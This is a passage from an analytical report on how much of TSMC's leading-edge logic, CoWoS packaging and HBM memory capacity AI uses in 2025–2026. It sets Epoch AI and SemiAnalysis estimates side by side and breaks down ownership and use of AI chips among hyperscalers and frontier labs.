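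The lower end is probably too low, partly because TSMC has tended to underestimate AI growth. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that in April 2024 Wei expected AI chips to reach about 20 percent of revenue by 2028, but accelerators came close to that level in 2025. Asked in July 2026 for a new growth rate, he declined to give a number and said only that it was stronger than before. In October he said the true rate "probably will be higher" than the January forecast.

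PCs and consoles are unlikely to explain the rest of the HPC growth. Wei told investors in July and again in October that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. He credited much of the additional demand to agentic AI, which needs more CPUs in AI data centres. These CPUs use the same leading-edge processes as accelerators, and TSMC works with customers to find a suitable split of wafers between the two. When assessing who takes leading-edge capacity, it makes sense to count an AI data centre's CPUs and network chips as AI demand. By that wider definition, AI very likely accounted for most of TSMC's growth. A foundry's accounts do not show how much of that growth came from developers of frontier models and how much from other users of the same data centres.

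### Revenue is not wafers

Both breakdowns measure revenue, and an advanced wafer sells for several times as much as an older one. Suppose a foundry sells 100 advanced wafers at $20,000 each and 300 older ones at $5,000 each. The advanced wafers bring in 57 percent of its revenue but make up 25 percent of its output. If the foundry then raises the price of advanced wafers by 10 percent and sells the same number of each, their share of revenue rises to 59 percent.

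Platform shares are based on all revenue, including packaging and testing, while node shares are based only on wafer revenue. Accelerators need far more expensive packaging than phone chips do, so HPC's share of revenue probably overstates its share of wafers, even among chips from the same node.

TSMC's margins give a rough idea of how much faster its revenue has grown than its output. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4 percent a year later. Production costs therefore rose 25 percent, from about NT$401 billion to about NT$502 billion, while revenue in Taiwanese dollars rose 51 percent. If output grew in step with costs, TSMC earned about 13 percent more US dollars per unit of output.

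Output could have grown faster than costs, however, because a fuller factory spreads its fixed costs over more wafers, and TSMC credits much of its margin to fuller factories and cost savings. The move to 2 nm has the opposite effect, because each 2 nm wafer costs more to make. Still, a gap this large suggests that rising revenue per chip accounts for a good part of the growth, as heise online's *TSMC breaks one trillion Taiwan dollars for the first time* had already observed of the fourth quarter of 2025. HPC accounts for 95 percent of the growth in TSMC's income, but its share of the additional wafers could be quite different.

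### No line for military customers

None of TSMC's platforms is military. A radar processor could be counted under HPC and a chip for a drone's camera under internet of things, and the accounts would not distinguish either from a chip sold for civilian use. TSMC also sells mostly to chip designers, so there are three or four sales between TSMC and a defence ministry that rents cloud servers.

Even if TSMC reported military sales on a separate line, that line might show zero. Because TSMC rounds to whole percentages, a group of customers would need to spend more than about $230 million in a quarter to register as 1 percent of revenue. Armed forces could account for more than $900 million of TSMC's sales in a year, a large chip budget for most defence ministries, and still show up as zero.

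Wei's explanations of the growth are weak evidence that military orders contributed little to it. In July he said that the strong signals came from TSMC's customers and from their customers, who are mainly cloud providers. When an analyst asked what had driven the increase in investment, he said it was all related to AI. In January he had also mentioned "sovereign AI", usually government-sponsored computing for national use, which could include some defence work, but he gave no figure for it. Wei would probably have mentioned military orders if they had contributed much to an additional $13.6 billion a quarter, though defence customers may prefer that he not discuss them.

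### The seller's interest in scarcity

TSMC's Wei told investors in July that the gap between demand and supply was "very big". An analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei would not give a number, so the 30 to 50 percent figure remains an assumption among financial analysts that TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied.

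Talk of a shortage benefits a supplier because customers who believe it order earlier, commit for longer and argue less about the price. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard the October call chiefly as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. Memory makers seem to have gained even more from scarcity. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 68. He added that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive it.

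Buyers have reasons to exaggerate their needs. A company that expects only part of its order may ask for more than it needs, and several companies may each plan to win the same market. Wei believes that every customer tries to tell him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks how far its customers' data centres have progressed, so that its chips do not end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites. These checks reduce the risk of counting the same demand twice, but TSMC does not publish its estimate.

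Some of TSMC's statements are more credible because they run against its interest. Wei admitted in July that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. By his account, packaging was still short four months after Chiam and colleagues judged it was no longer the main constraint.

Among mature nodes, he named only two product groups in short supply, power-management chips and sensors, and linked both to AI data centres. He said demand for most other mature chips was weak, which a seller trying only to talk up scarcity would be unlikely to admit.

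TSMC's spending is stronger evidence of demand than its statements, because the company would be left with idle factories if the demand turned out to be exaggerated. TSMC began 2026 with a plan to invest $52 to $56 billion and in July raised it to between $60 and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent going to advanced processes. Part of the increase reflects more expensive equipment, as Wei acknowledged, so the budget has grown faster than the capacity it will buy. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned level, but it is now building new 3 nm factories years after the node's launch.

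## Estimates of how much wafer, memory and packaging capacity AI uses

TSMC's accounts do not show how many wafers each customer gets, and they leave out HBM. Outside estimates seem to differ widely. Epoch AI finds that AI chips took about 10 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025. Chiam and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put AI at just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. Much of the gap, but not all of it, comes from differences in what the figures count.

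### From chips to components

For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI sets the components in Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips against an estimate of world supply. It counts the components with three formulas:

*logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

*CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)*

*HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield*

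Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package takes its logic dies and memory with it. The number of pieces that fit on a round wafer follows from a standard approximation, in which *d* is the usable diameter and *A* the area of one piece:

*pieces per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

The second term subtracts the incomplete pieces around the edge. Epoch AI allows for 3 mm of waste at the edge, so *d* is 294 mm.

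Suppose a designer orders a million GPUs, each with two dies of 830 square millimetres and eight HBM stacks measuring 11 by 11 mm. The dies-per-wafer formula gives 59 dies per logic wafer. If 70 percent of dies and 95 percent of packages work, each wafer yields about 20 GPUs, and the order needs 51,000 logic wafers. The interposer under each GPU must hold both dies and all eight stacks, so it covers at least 2,630 square millimetres. Only 13 interposers fit on a packaging wafer, so the order needs 81,000 packaging wafers.

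Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply a world supply of 3.83 million leading-edge logic wafers but only about 645,000 CoWoS wafers. The million GPUs would therefore use 1.3 percent of the logic supply and nearly 13 percent of the packaging supply. AI can use most of the packaging supply and only a small share of the logic supply, mainly because phones and PCs also need leading-edge logic but hardly any of them need CoWoS.

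The supply estimates are rougher than the formulas. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed wafer price. In the fourth quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. Assuming TSMC has 90 percent of the market, the world total is about 445,000. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between industry estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's figures for the total market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. If the four designers buy newer, more expensive memory than other buyers, their share of the gigabytes is smaller than their share of the dollars.

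Timing and unsold stock complicate the chip counts. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip's sale, and that packaging and HBM follow about two weeks later. It also counts chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not sold, which have used scarce capacity without yet adding to anyone's computing power. It estimates their number by dividing the value of the companies' inventories by the production cost of a chip. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s, probably meant for China. At $3,480 each, their components cost $2.4 billion, almost 5 percent of what the four designers spent on components that year.

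### What the four designers took

| Component | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 nm and 5 nm classes | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

In 2024 the four took 7.1 percent of the logic and about 66 percent of the HBM. Nvidia's memory purchases nearly tripled in a year, partly because its newer chips have more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100.

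The same estimates also measure growth in wafers, which TSMC's revenue figures do not. World supply of leading-edge logic rose by about 1.33 million wafers between 2024 and 2025. The four designers' use rose from about 177,000 to 383,000, so they took roughly 15 percent of the increase. HPC, a broader category, accounted for about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue growth that year. The four designers' spending on HBM, however, rose by $19.4 billion while the whole market grew by $17 billion, so other buyers spent less than before.

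Several outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce's estimates of the four designers' HBM purchases in 2025 add up to 95 percent of the market, somewhat above Epoch AI's 90 percent. Not all of these checks are independent, however. For example, the website SemiWiki is a source for both the packaging capacity in the model and some of the customer shares that Epoch AI compares with its results.

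The supply that the four did not take includes components for AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several other companies, which Epoch AI does not track. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers outside the four. US export controls were about to cut off Chinese purchases, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December. At the prices of older HBM, those stacks would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or roughly half or more of the $2.65 billion, and many of them were probably for AI chips. The shares in the table are therefore better read as a minimum for AI as a whole.

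### Why Epoch AI gives several figures

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the four designers used "over 90%" of CoWoS capacity in 2025. When it announced the newer data, it gave a share of roughly 80 to 85 percent, which describes the later part of the year. The four used 99 percent in the first quarter, then 83, 86 and 84 percent as TSMC expanded, for the 87 percent average in the table.

The estimates of 87 percent and "over 90" percent differ because they use different figures for packaging capacity. In the earlier version, Epoch AI compared the chips of 2025 with capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, when TSMC could package 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The newer version assigns the chips to the quarters in which they were packaged and compares them with calendar-year capacity of 645,000 wafers. Eighty-seven percent of 645,000 is about 560,000 wafers, which is 90 to 97 percent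 of the smaller capacity in the earlier version. The two estimates are therefore consistent with AI having used the same amount of packaging.

The earlier 12 percent for logic has the same explanation. It covered supply from September 2024 to August 2025, which was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and 383,000 wafers would be 11 to 12 percent of that. A third figure, the 11 percent that Epoch AI gave in May for 2024 and 2025 together, is harder to reconcile with 7.1 percent for 2024. The difference probably reflects a later revision of the data.

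### The 3 nm forecast

The figure of just under 60 percent covers more kinds of chips, because Chiam and colleagues count accelerators, the host CPUs that run beside them and the networking chips that connect them. All of these are moving to 3 nm at once. Nvidia's Rubin platform, for instance, uses 3 nm for its GPU, its Vera CPU and its NVLink switches. Phones and other processors take most of the rest. The forecast puts AI at 86 percent of 3 nm output in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nm and partly because AI buyers are pushing them out.

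These figures come from SemiAnalysis's proprietary models of foundries and accelerators. Outsiders can check the total number of wafers, but not how the models divide them between AI and other uses. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, which is reasonably close to the 1.28 million that Epoch AI estimated from revenue.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to use more 3 nm wafers than Apple "by 4Q27". In March it expected AI to use 86 percent of 3 nm wafers over the whole of 2027, leaving 14 percent for Apple and everyone else. On that forecast Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, would surely overtake Apple well before the last quarter. Either the January date was a very cautious outer limit or the firm's model changed considerably in two months. The 86 percent figure is very uncertain in any case,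 because it depends on how quickly phone makers switch nodes and how much 3 nm capacity TSMC can add.

Later evidence supports the direction of the forecast. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC had raised 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and still could not meet demand. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported that by August the company was on track to reach 180,000 wafers a month two to three months early, on strong orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell AI chips. Both reports rely on unnamed supply-chain sources, but they agree with each other and with what TSMC told investors.

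Epoch AI's shares have no comparable update. In late November 2026 the series still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Extending it would require a new wafer price. If wafers make up the same share of TSMC's revenue as a year earlier, 3 nm wafers brought in about $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the old price of $20,000 per wafer, that revenue would imply 670,000 wafers, but reported capacity allows only 525,000 to 540,000. The average price was probably nearer $25,000, so using the old price would overstate supply and understate AI's share of it.

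### From 10 percent to 60 percent

The two estimates cover different years, nodes and kinds of chips. In 2025 most accelerators still used the 5 nm class, and Epoch AI thought that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. Counting only 3 nm wafers in 2025 would therefore have made AI's share look smaller than it was across the leading edge, or at least no larger. In 2026 new accelerators are arriving on 3 nm, so counting only that node makes AI's share look much larger than it is across the leading edge.

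Putting both estimates on the same base requires assuming that TSMC will make about 2 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, as the reported monthly capacities suggest, and that its 5 nm output will stay near the 2.17 million wafers of 2025.

| What is counted | AI wafers | Total wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four designers' accelerators, 2025, on 3 and 5 nm | 0.38 million | 3.83 million | 10% |
| AI accelerators, CPUs and networking, 2026, on 3 nm | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 60% |
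| The same 1.2 million, against 3 and 5 nm together | 1.2 million | 4.2 million | 29% |

As a share of wafers from both nodes, the figure falls from 60 to 29 percent. The true share for 2026 must be somewhat higher, because the 29 percent leaves out Blackwell chips, which are made on 5 nm and which SemiAnalysis forecasts will still outsell Rubin that year. Including 2 nm wafers in the total would make the share a little lower. Roughly 30 to 40 percent seems a fair estimate of the share of leading-edge wafers used for all AI-related silicon in 2026, compared with 10 percent for the four designers' accelerators in 2025.

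Even so, AI's use of wafers more than triples in a year, and growth in accelerators explains only part of the increase. Packaging gives a rough idea of how many more accelerators there could be. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces Morgan Stanley estimates in which CoWoS output grows from 670,000 wafers in 2025 to a million in 2026. If logic wafers grew at the same rate, the four designers' accelerators would need about 570,000, some on 5 nm. CPUs and networking chips would then have to account for more than half of AI's 1.2 million 3 nm wafers.

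This seems high, though it is possible because agentic AI has raised demand for CPUs. If TSMC makes fewer 3 nm wafers than the trade reports suggest, the gap would be smaller but would not disappear. The more likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis estimates fewer accelerators per wafer than Epoch AI does, as one of SemiAnalysis's own examples suggests.

### How many GPUs a phone wafer could become

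Chiam and colleagues ask what would happen if weak phone sales freed some 3 nm capacity. They put phone makers' 3 nm wafers for 2026 at 437,000. Moving a quarter of them to AI would allow TSMC to make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7:

*25% × 437,000 = 109,000 wafers*

*700,000 ÷ 109,000 = 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer*

*1,500,000 ÷ 109,000 = 13.7 TPUs per wafer*

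A simple count gives two to four times as many Rubin GPUs per wafer as the example. If each GPU has two compute dies close to the largest size lithography can print, as Blackwell does, a wafer holds 59 dies, enough for 29 GPUs before any losses. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent. If 95 percent of packages work, that leaves 14 to 24 GPUs per wafer.

Defects alone cannot plausibly explain the difference. A count of 6.4 GPUs would mean that only about 23 percent of the dies worked, on a process that TSMC has run in volume since 2023. The example may instead include each GPU's share of the Vera CPUs, switches and network chips that ship with it, since a buyer cannot use the GPU without them. But these other chips would then have to take up more wafer area than the GPU's own compute dies, probably about twice as much. Delays could also contribute, because a wafer started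 late in 2026 becomes a GPU only in 2027. Part of the gap remains unexplained because SemiAnalysis does not publish the die sizes and yields behind the example.

If 6.4 is the right number, every extra Rubin GPU takes far more logic capacity away from phones than Epoch AI's approach would suggest, which would help explain the shortage at 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. If all of them were 3 nm chips, at 13.7 per wafer, they would have used about 58,000 wafers, or 11 percent of a quarter's 3 nm output.

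Chiam and colleagues point out that logic wafers alone would not be enough. At 288 gigabytes each, 0.7 million Rubin GPUs would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly 5 percent of the world demand that Chiam and colleagues estimate for 2026. The GPUs would also need around 57,000 CoWoS wafers by the earlier geometric calculation, close to 6 percent of the year's output. Because HBM and CoWoS capacity are both in short supply, many of the wafers freed from phones could be held up by a lack of memory.

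### Why HBM uses so many memory wafers

HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, with HBM4 near the upper end according to Chiam and colleagues, even though the memory cells are much the same. Each HBM die needs room for thousands of vertical connections through the silicon and for the circuits that move data across a very wide interface, which take up area that an ordinary memory chip would fill with cells. HBM4 loses more of this area because it doubles the number of data connections per stack.

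Stacking adds losses. A manufacturer can test dies before stacking them, but the bonding can still fail, and one bad layer can ruin the rest. Suppose an HBM die stores half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM, and each layer of a stack has a 97 percent chance of surviving assembly:

*12 layers: 0.97¹² = 69% of stacks work, so wafer use per bit = 2 ÷ 0.69 = 2.9 times*

*16 layers: 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of stacks work, so wafer use per bit = 2 ÷ 0.61 = 3.3 times*

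The inputs are invented, but they show how small disadvantages multiply and why taller stacks use more silicon even when the dies stay the same. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to transfer about 11 gigabits a second through each connection, a speed that Chiam and colleagues report memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields.

The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026. Because HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it takes 22 to 28 percent of DRAM wafers. This share excludes the ordinary DRAM in AI servers, which is also growing. Each Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor.

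A slump in consumer demand could help AI only to a limited extent, because the capacity that makes ordinary DRAM would yield a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. If that capacity made HBM instead, it would meet 20 to 27 percent of the demand. They forecast a decline of 10 to 15 percent, which would free less.

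Memory makers may not want to convert ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. HBM used to earn better margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave them a reason to expand it. By early 2026, the shortage had pushed margins on ordinary DRAM near or above those on contracted HBM. AI companies that want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it in the next round of contracts.

### From packaging to memory to logic

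A buyer can increase its supply of a component more easily when its share is small, because it can outbid other buyers. If the AI industry used 10 percent of logic wafers, it could double its use by buying one in nine of everyone else's wafers, if it paid enough. According to Epoch AI, the four designers accounted for 97 percent of HBM in the last quarter of 2025. With almost no other buyers to outbid, they can increase their use only as fast as suppliers increase production.

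Packaging reached that state first. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, although figures for single quarters are unreliable because they depend on a straight-line estimate of capacity. TSMC then nearly doubled its monthly capacity within a year. Packaging also has more substitutes than the other components. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's customers can send some of the work to specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, or use Intel's EMIB.

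Memory supply tightened as packaging constraints eased, because more packages required more HBM and each new chip needed more of it than the last. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Export controls had closed the Chinese market and freed some supply, but American orders soon absorbed it. Epoch AI calls HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chips as of late 2025. Major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines in them, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than memory makers' own statements.

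Logic was the last to become a constraint, and its price did little to hold AI designers back. Logic dies were only 13 percent of component spending in late 2025, so the 15 percent price rise for 3 nm wafers that TechNode reported would add about 2 percent to the cost of an accelerator's components. The same increase would affect a phone maker more, because a phone sells for far less than a $30,000 accelerator. Once AI designers had all moved to 3 nm, they were held back because TSMC had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which chip machines stand. More money cannot fix this quickly because TSMC has to construct a building before it can install the machines. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortfall to last two years. Stratechery reported that TSMC's Wei had already said early in 2026 that AI companies were short of chips, not power.

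This order is not fixed, because when one shortage eases, demand runs into the next and sometimes returns to an earlier one. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as easing in March 2026, partly because TSMC saw no point in packaging capacity for wafers it could not make. By September, packaging was short again, along with both of the newest nodes, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. One reason may be that processors for agentic AI have begun to compete with accelerators for packaging. Morgan Stanley expects such processors to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 and lower Nvidia's, Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*.

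New logic capacity is coming slowly. TSMC told investors in October that a new 3 nm factory in Tainan would start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter, according to 张. A second new factory in Tainan and one in Japan follow in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, which should draw phone makers away from 3 nm. Phone makers will have to share 2 nm capacity with other customers too. SemiAnalysis puts Apple's share of 2 nm wafers at 48 percent, the first time in a decade that Apple has not dominated a new TSMC node.

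## Who owns AI chips and what they run on them

AI accelerators used about a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers and nine-tenths of HBM in 2025, but those shares cover everything from ChatGPT to the ranking of Instagram posts. Testing whether frontier AI creates outsized demand requires knowing how many accelerators the developers of the most capable models use. Epoch AI has published separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them.

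Both use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, so it suits training better than inference.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from vendors' revenue and typical prices, then divides them among owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies.

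Nvidia's sales are harder to divide. The company tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, but not how much comes from each. Epoch AI fills in the shares from analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and checks them against the companies' capital spending. For most of 2025 it gives Microsoft 21 percent of the revenue, Meta about 13, Amazon and Google about 9 each, and Oracle 7 to 8. It then adjusts for the discount that large buyers get:

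*chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. If they have half the market and a 10 percent discount, they get 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer.

At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The five hyperscalers held 71 percent of it, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

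| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 34% |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.6 | 3% |
| Others | 3.4 | 17% |

Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are 4.3 to 5.9 million for Google's holding and 1.9 to 2.8 million for Meta's. CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips. Smaller neoclouds probably hold much of the total in the last row.

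The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10 percent of chips since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two methods agree fairly well once smuggling is included.

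### Who uses them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so their computing power is listed under other companies in the ownership table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had available at the end of 2025.

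| Developer | Median, million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for electric power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's figure for its electric power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its data centres |

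The estimate of OpenAI's chips is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI had the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic is based on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI widens the interval for this estimate because OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small.

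For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the calculation starts with everything Google owns:

*4.98 million × 69% in operation × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) = 1.58 million*

The 50 percent figure comes from Google's finance chief, who said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is guessing when it attributes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half to DeepMind's models. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40 percent of Google's computing capacity. If that is right, DeepMind's total is probably more than half of Google's fleet, higher than the 46 percent in the formula.

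### How much of it is frontier AI

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Not all of the 20 million sold were running by the end of 2025, because chips take weeks or months to install. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a delay of one quarter leaves about 16 million in operation, of which the five labs used 38 percent. A delay of two quarters leaves 12 million. It also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which depend on the same delay, so the five labs used about 47 percent.

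The same estimates allow a rough breakdown of the 16 million:

| Use, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers | 6.1 | 38% |
| Meta's advertising and recommendations | 0.8 | 5% |
| Google's other internal uses | 0.7 | 5% |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% |

Recommendation systems choose the posts and advertisements that each user sees. Many now use large transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The figure for Meta is uncertain because it comes partly from SemiAnalysis's models and partly from offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending included buildings and ordinary servers.

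Nobody has published a good breakdown of the last row. It covers chips used by ordinary cloud customers, smaller AI developers, companies running open models, Chinese firms, and Microsoft's and Amazon's own products. It also includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, perhaps 0.4 million H100-equivalents at most. Counting those as frontier AI would raise frontier AI's share from 38 to 41 percent.

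The five developers' share of growth was higher than their share of the stock. Epoch AI's medians for them at the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so they gained 4.7 million in a year. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the part in operation also tripled, it grew by 10.7 million, and the five accounted for about 44 percent of the increase. If their chips contain the same mix of parts as other AI chips, the five would account for roughly 40 percent of the HBM made in 2025 but only 4 or 5 percent of leading-edge logic wafers. Measured by share of capacity, frontier developers' demand that year was therefore outsized for memory but modest for logic.

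Their share has probably risen since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025. If both companies quadrupled their computing power in 2026 while the world's total tripled, their combined share would rise from 18 to 24 percent. The growth in spending somewhat overstates the growth in computing power, because the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

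### Training, experiments and inference

Leaks and press reports give the best evidence of how developers divide their computing. Epoch AI compiled the OpenAI figures for 2024 from press reports and based the Anthropic figures on its reading of the company's projections near the end of 2025.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
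| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

OpenAI's row for 2025 leaves out the inference that Microsoft runs for itself. The upper estimate for that inference is equal to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and including it would lower research's share to 40 percent. For DeepMind, the only evidence is Alphabet's accounts, which weakly suggest that research used roughly a million H100-equivalents, or about 60 percent of the laboratory's total.

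Epoch AI finds that final training runs, which produce the finished models, accounted for a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went to experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

If all five leading developers used 50 to 60 percent of their chips for research and training, that work took up about a fifth of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Final training runs were a small part of that fifth, so most AI computing went to uses other than training ever-larger models.

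### Whether inference runs on older chips

If developers trained on new chips and moved inference to old ones, growth in inference would add less to demand for the newest factories' output. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, let alone which jobs run on them, so the evidence on whether they do this is indirect.

Rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, one test of demand, were still rising in early 2026. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 newer Blackwells, and part of the newer Colossus 2. If that part has as much computing power as all of Colossus 1, the price is about $3 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $2 that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 in 2025. Anthropic was looking for capacity because demand for its models had jumped, so many of those Hoppers probably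 run inference.

OpenAI mostly rents chips on multiyear contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI had about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, but the Blackwells supplied 63 percent of the computing power. The model assumes this mix of chips based on Nvidia's sales, not on direct observation of OpenAI's fleet.

High prices for old chips may also reflect a shortage of new ones, so they don't show that buyers prefer Hoppers. Using old chips also saves only a limited amount of leading-edge capacity, because a stock that triples in a year consists mostly of chips less than a year old. Hopper is itself a 5 nm-class product, so even the "old" chips in this market are leading edge. The rental market provides good evidence that inference can run on chips one or two generations old, but no evidence that it can do without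 advanced manufacturing.

### Companies and governments

The estimates so far sort chips by company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also sorts them by sector. Its dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, drawn from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. A system qualified if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer at the time it started up.

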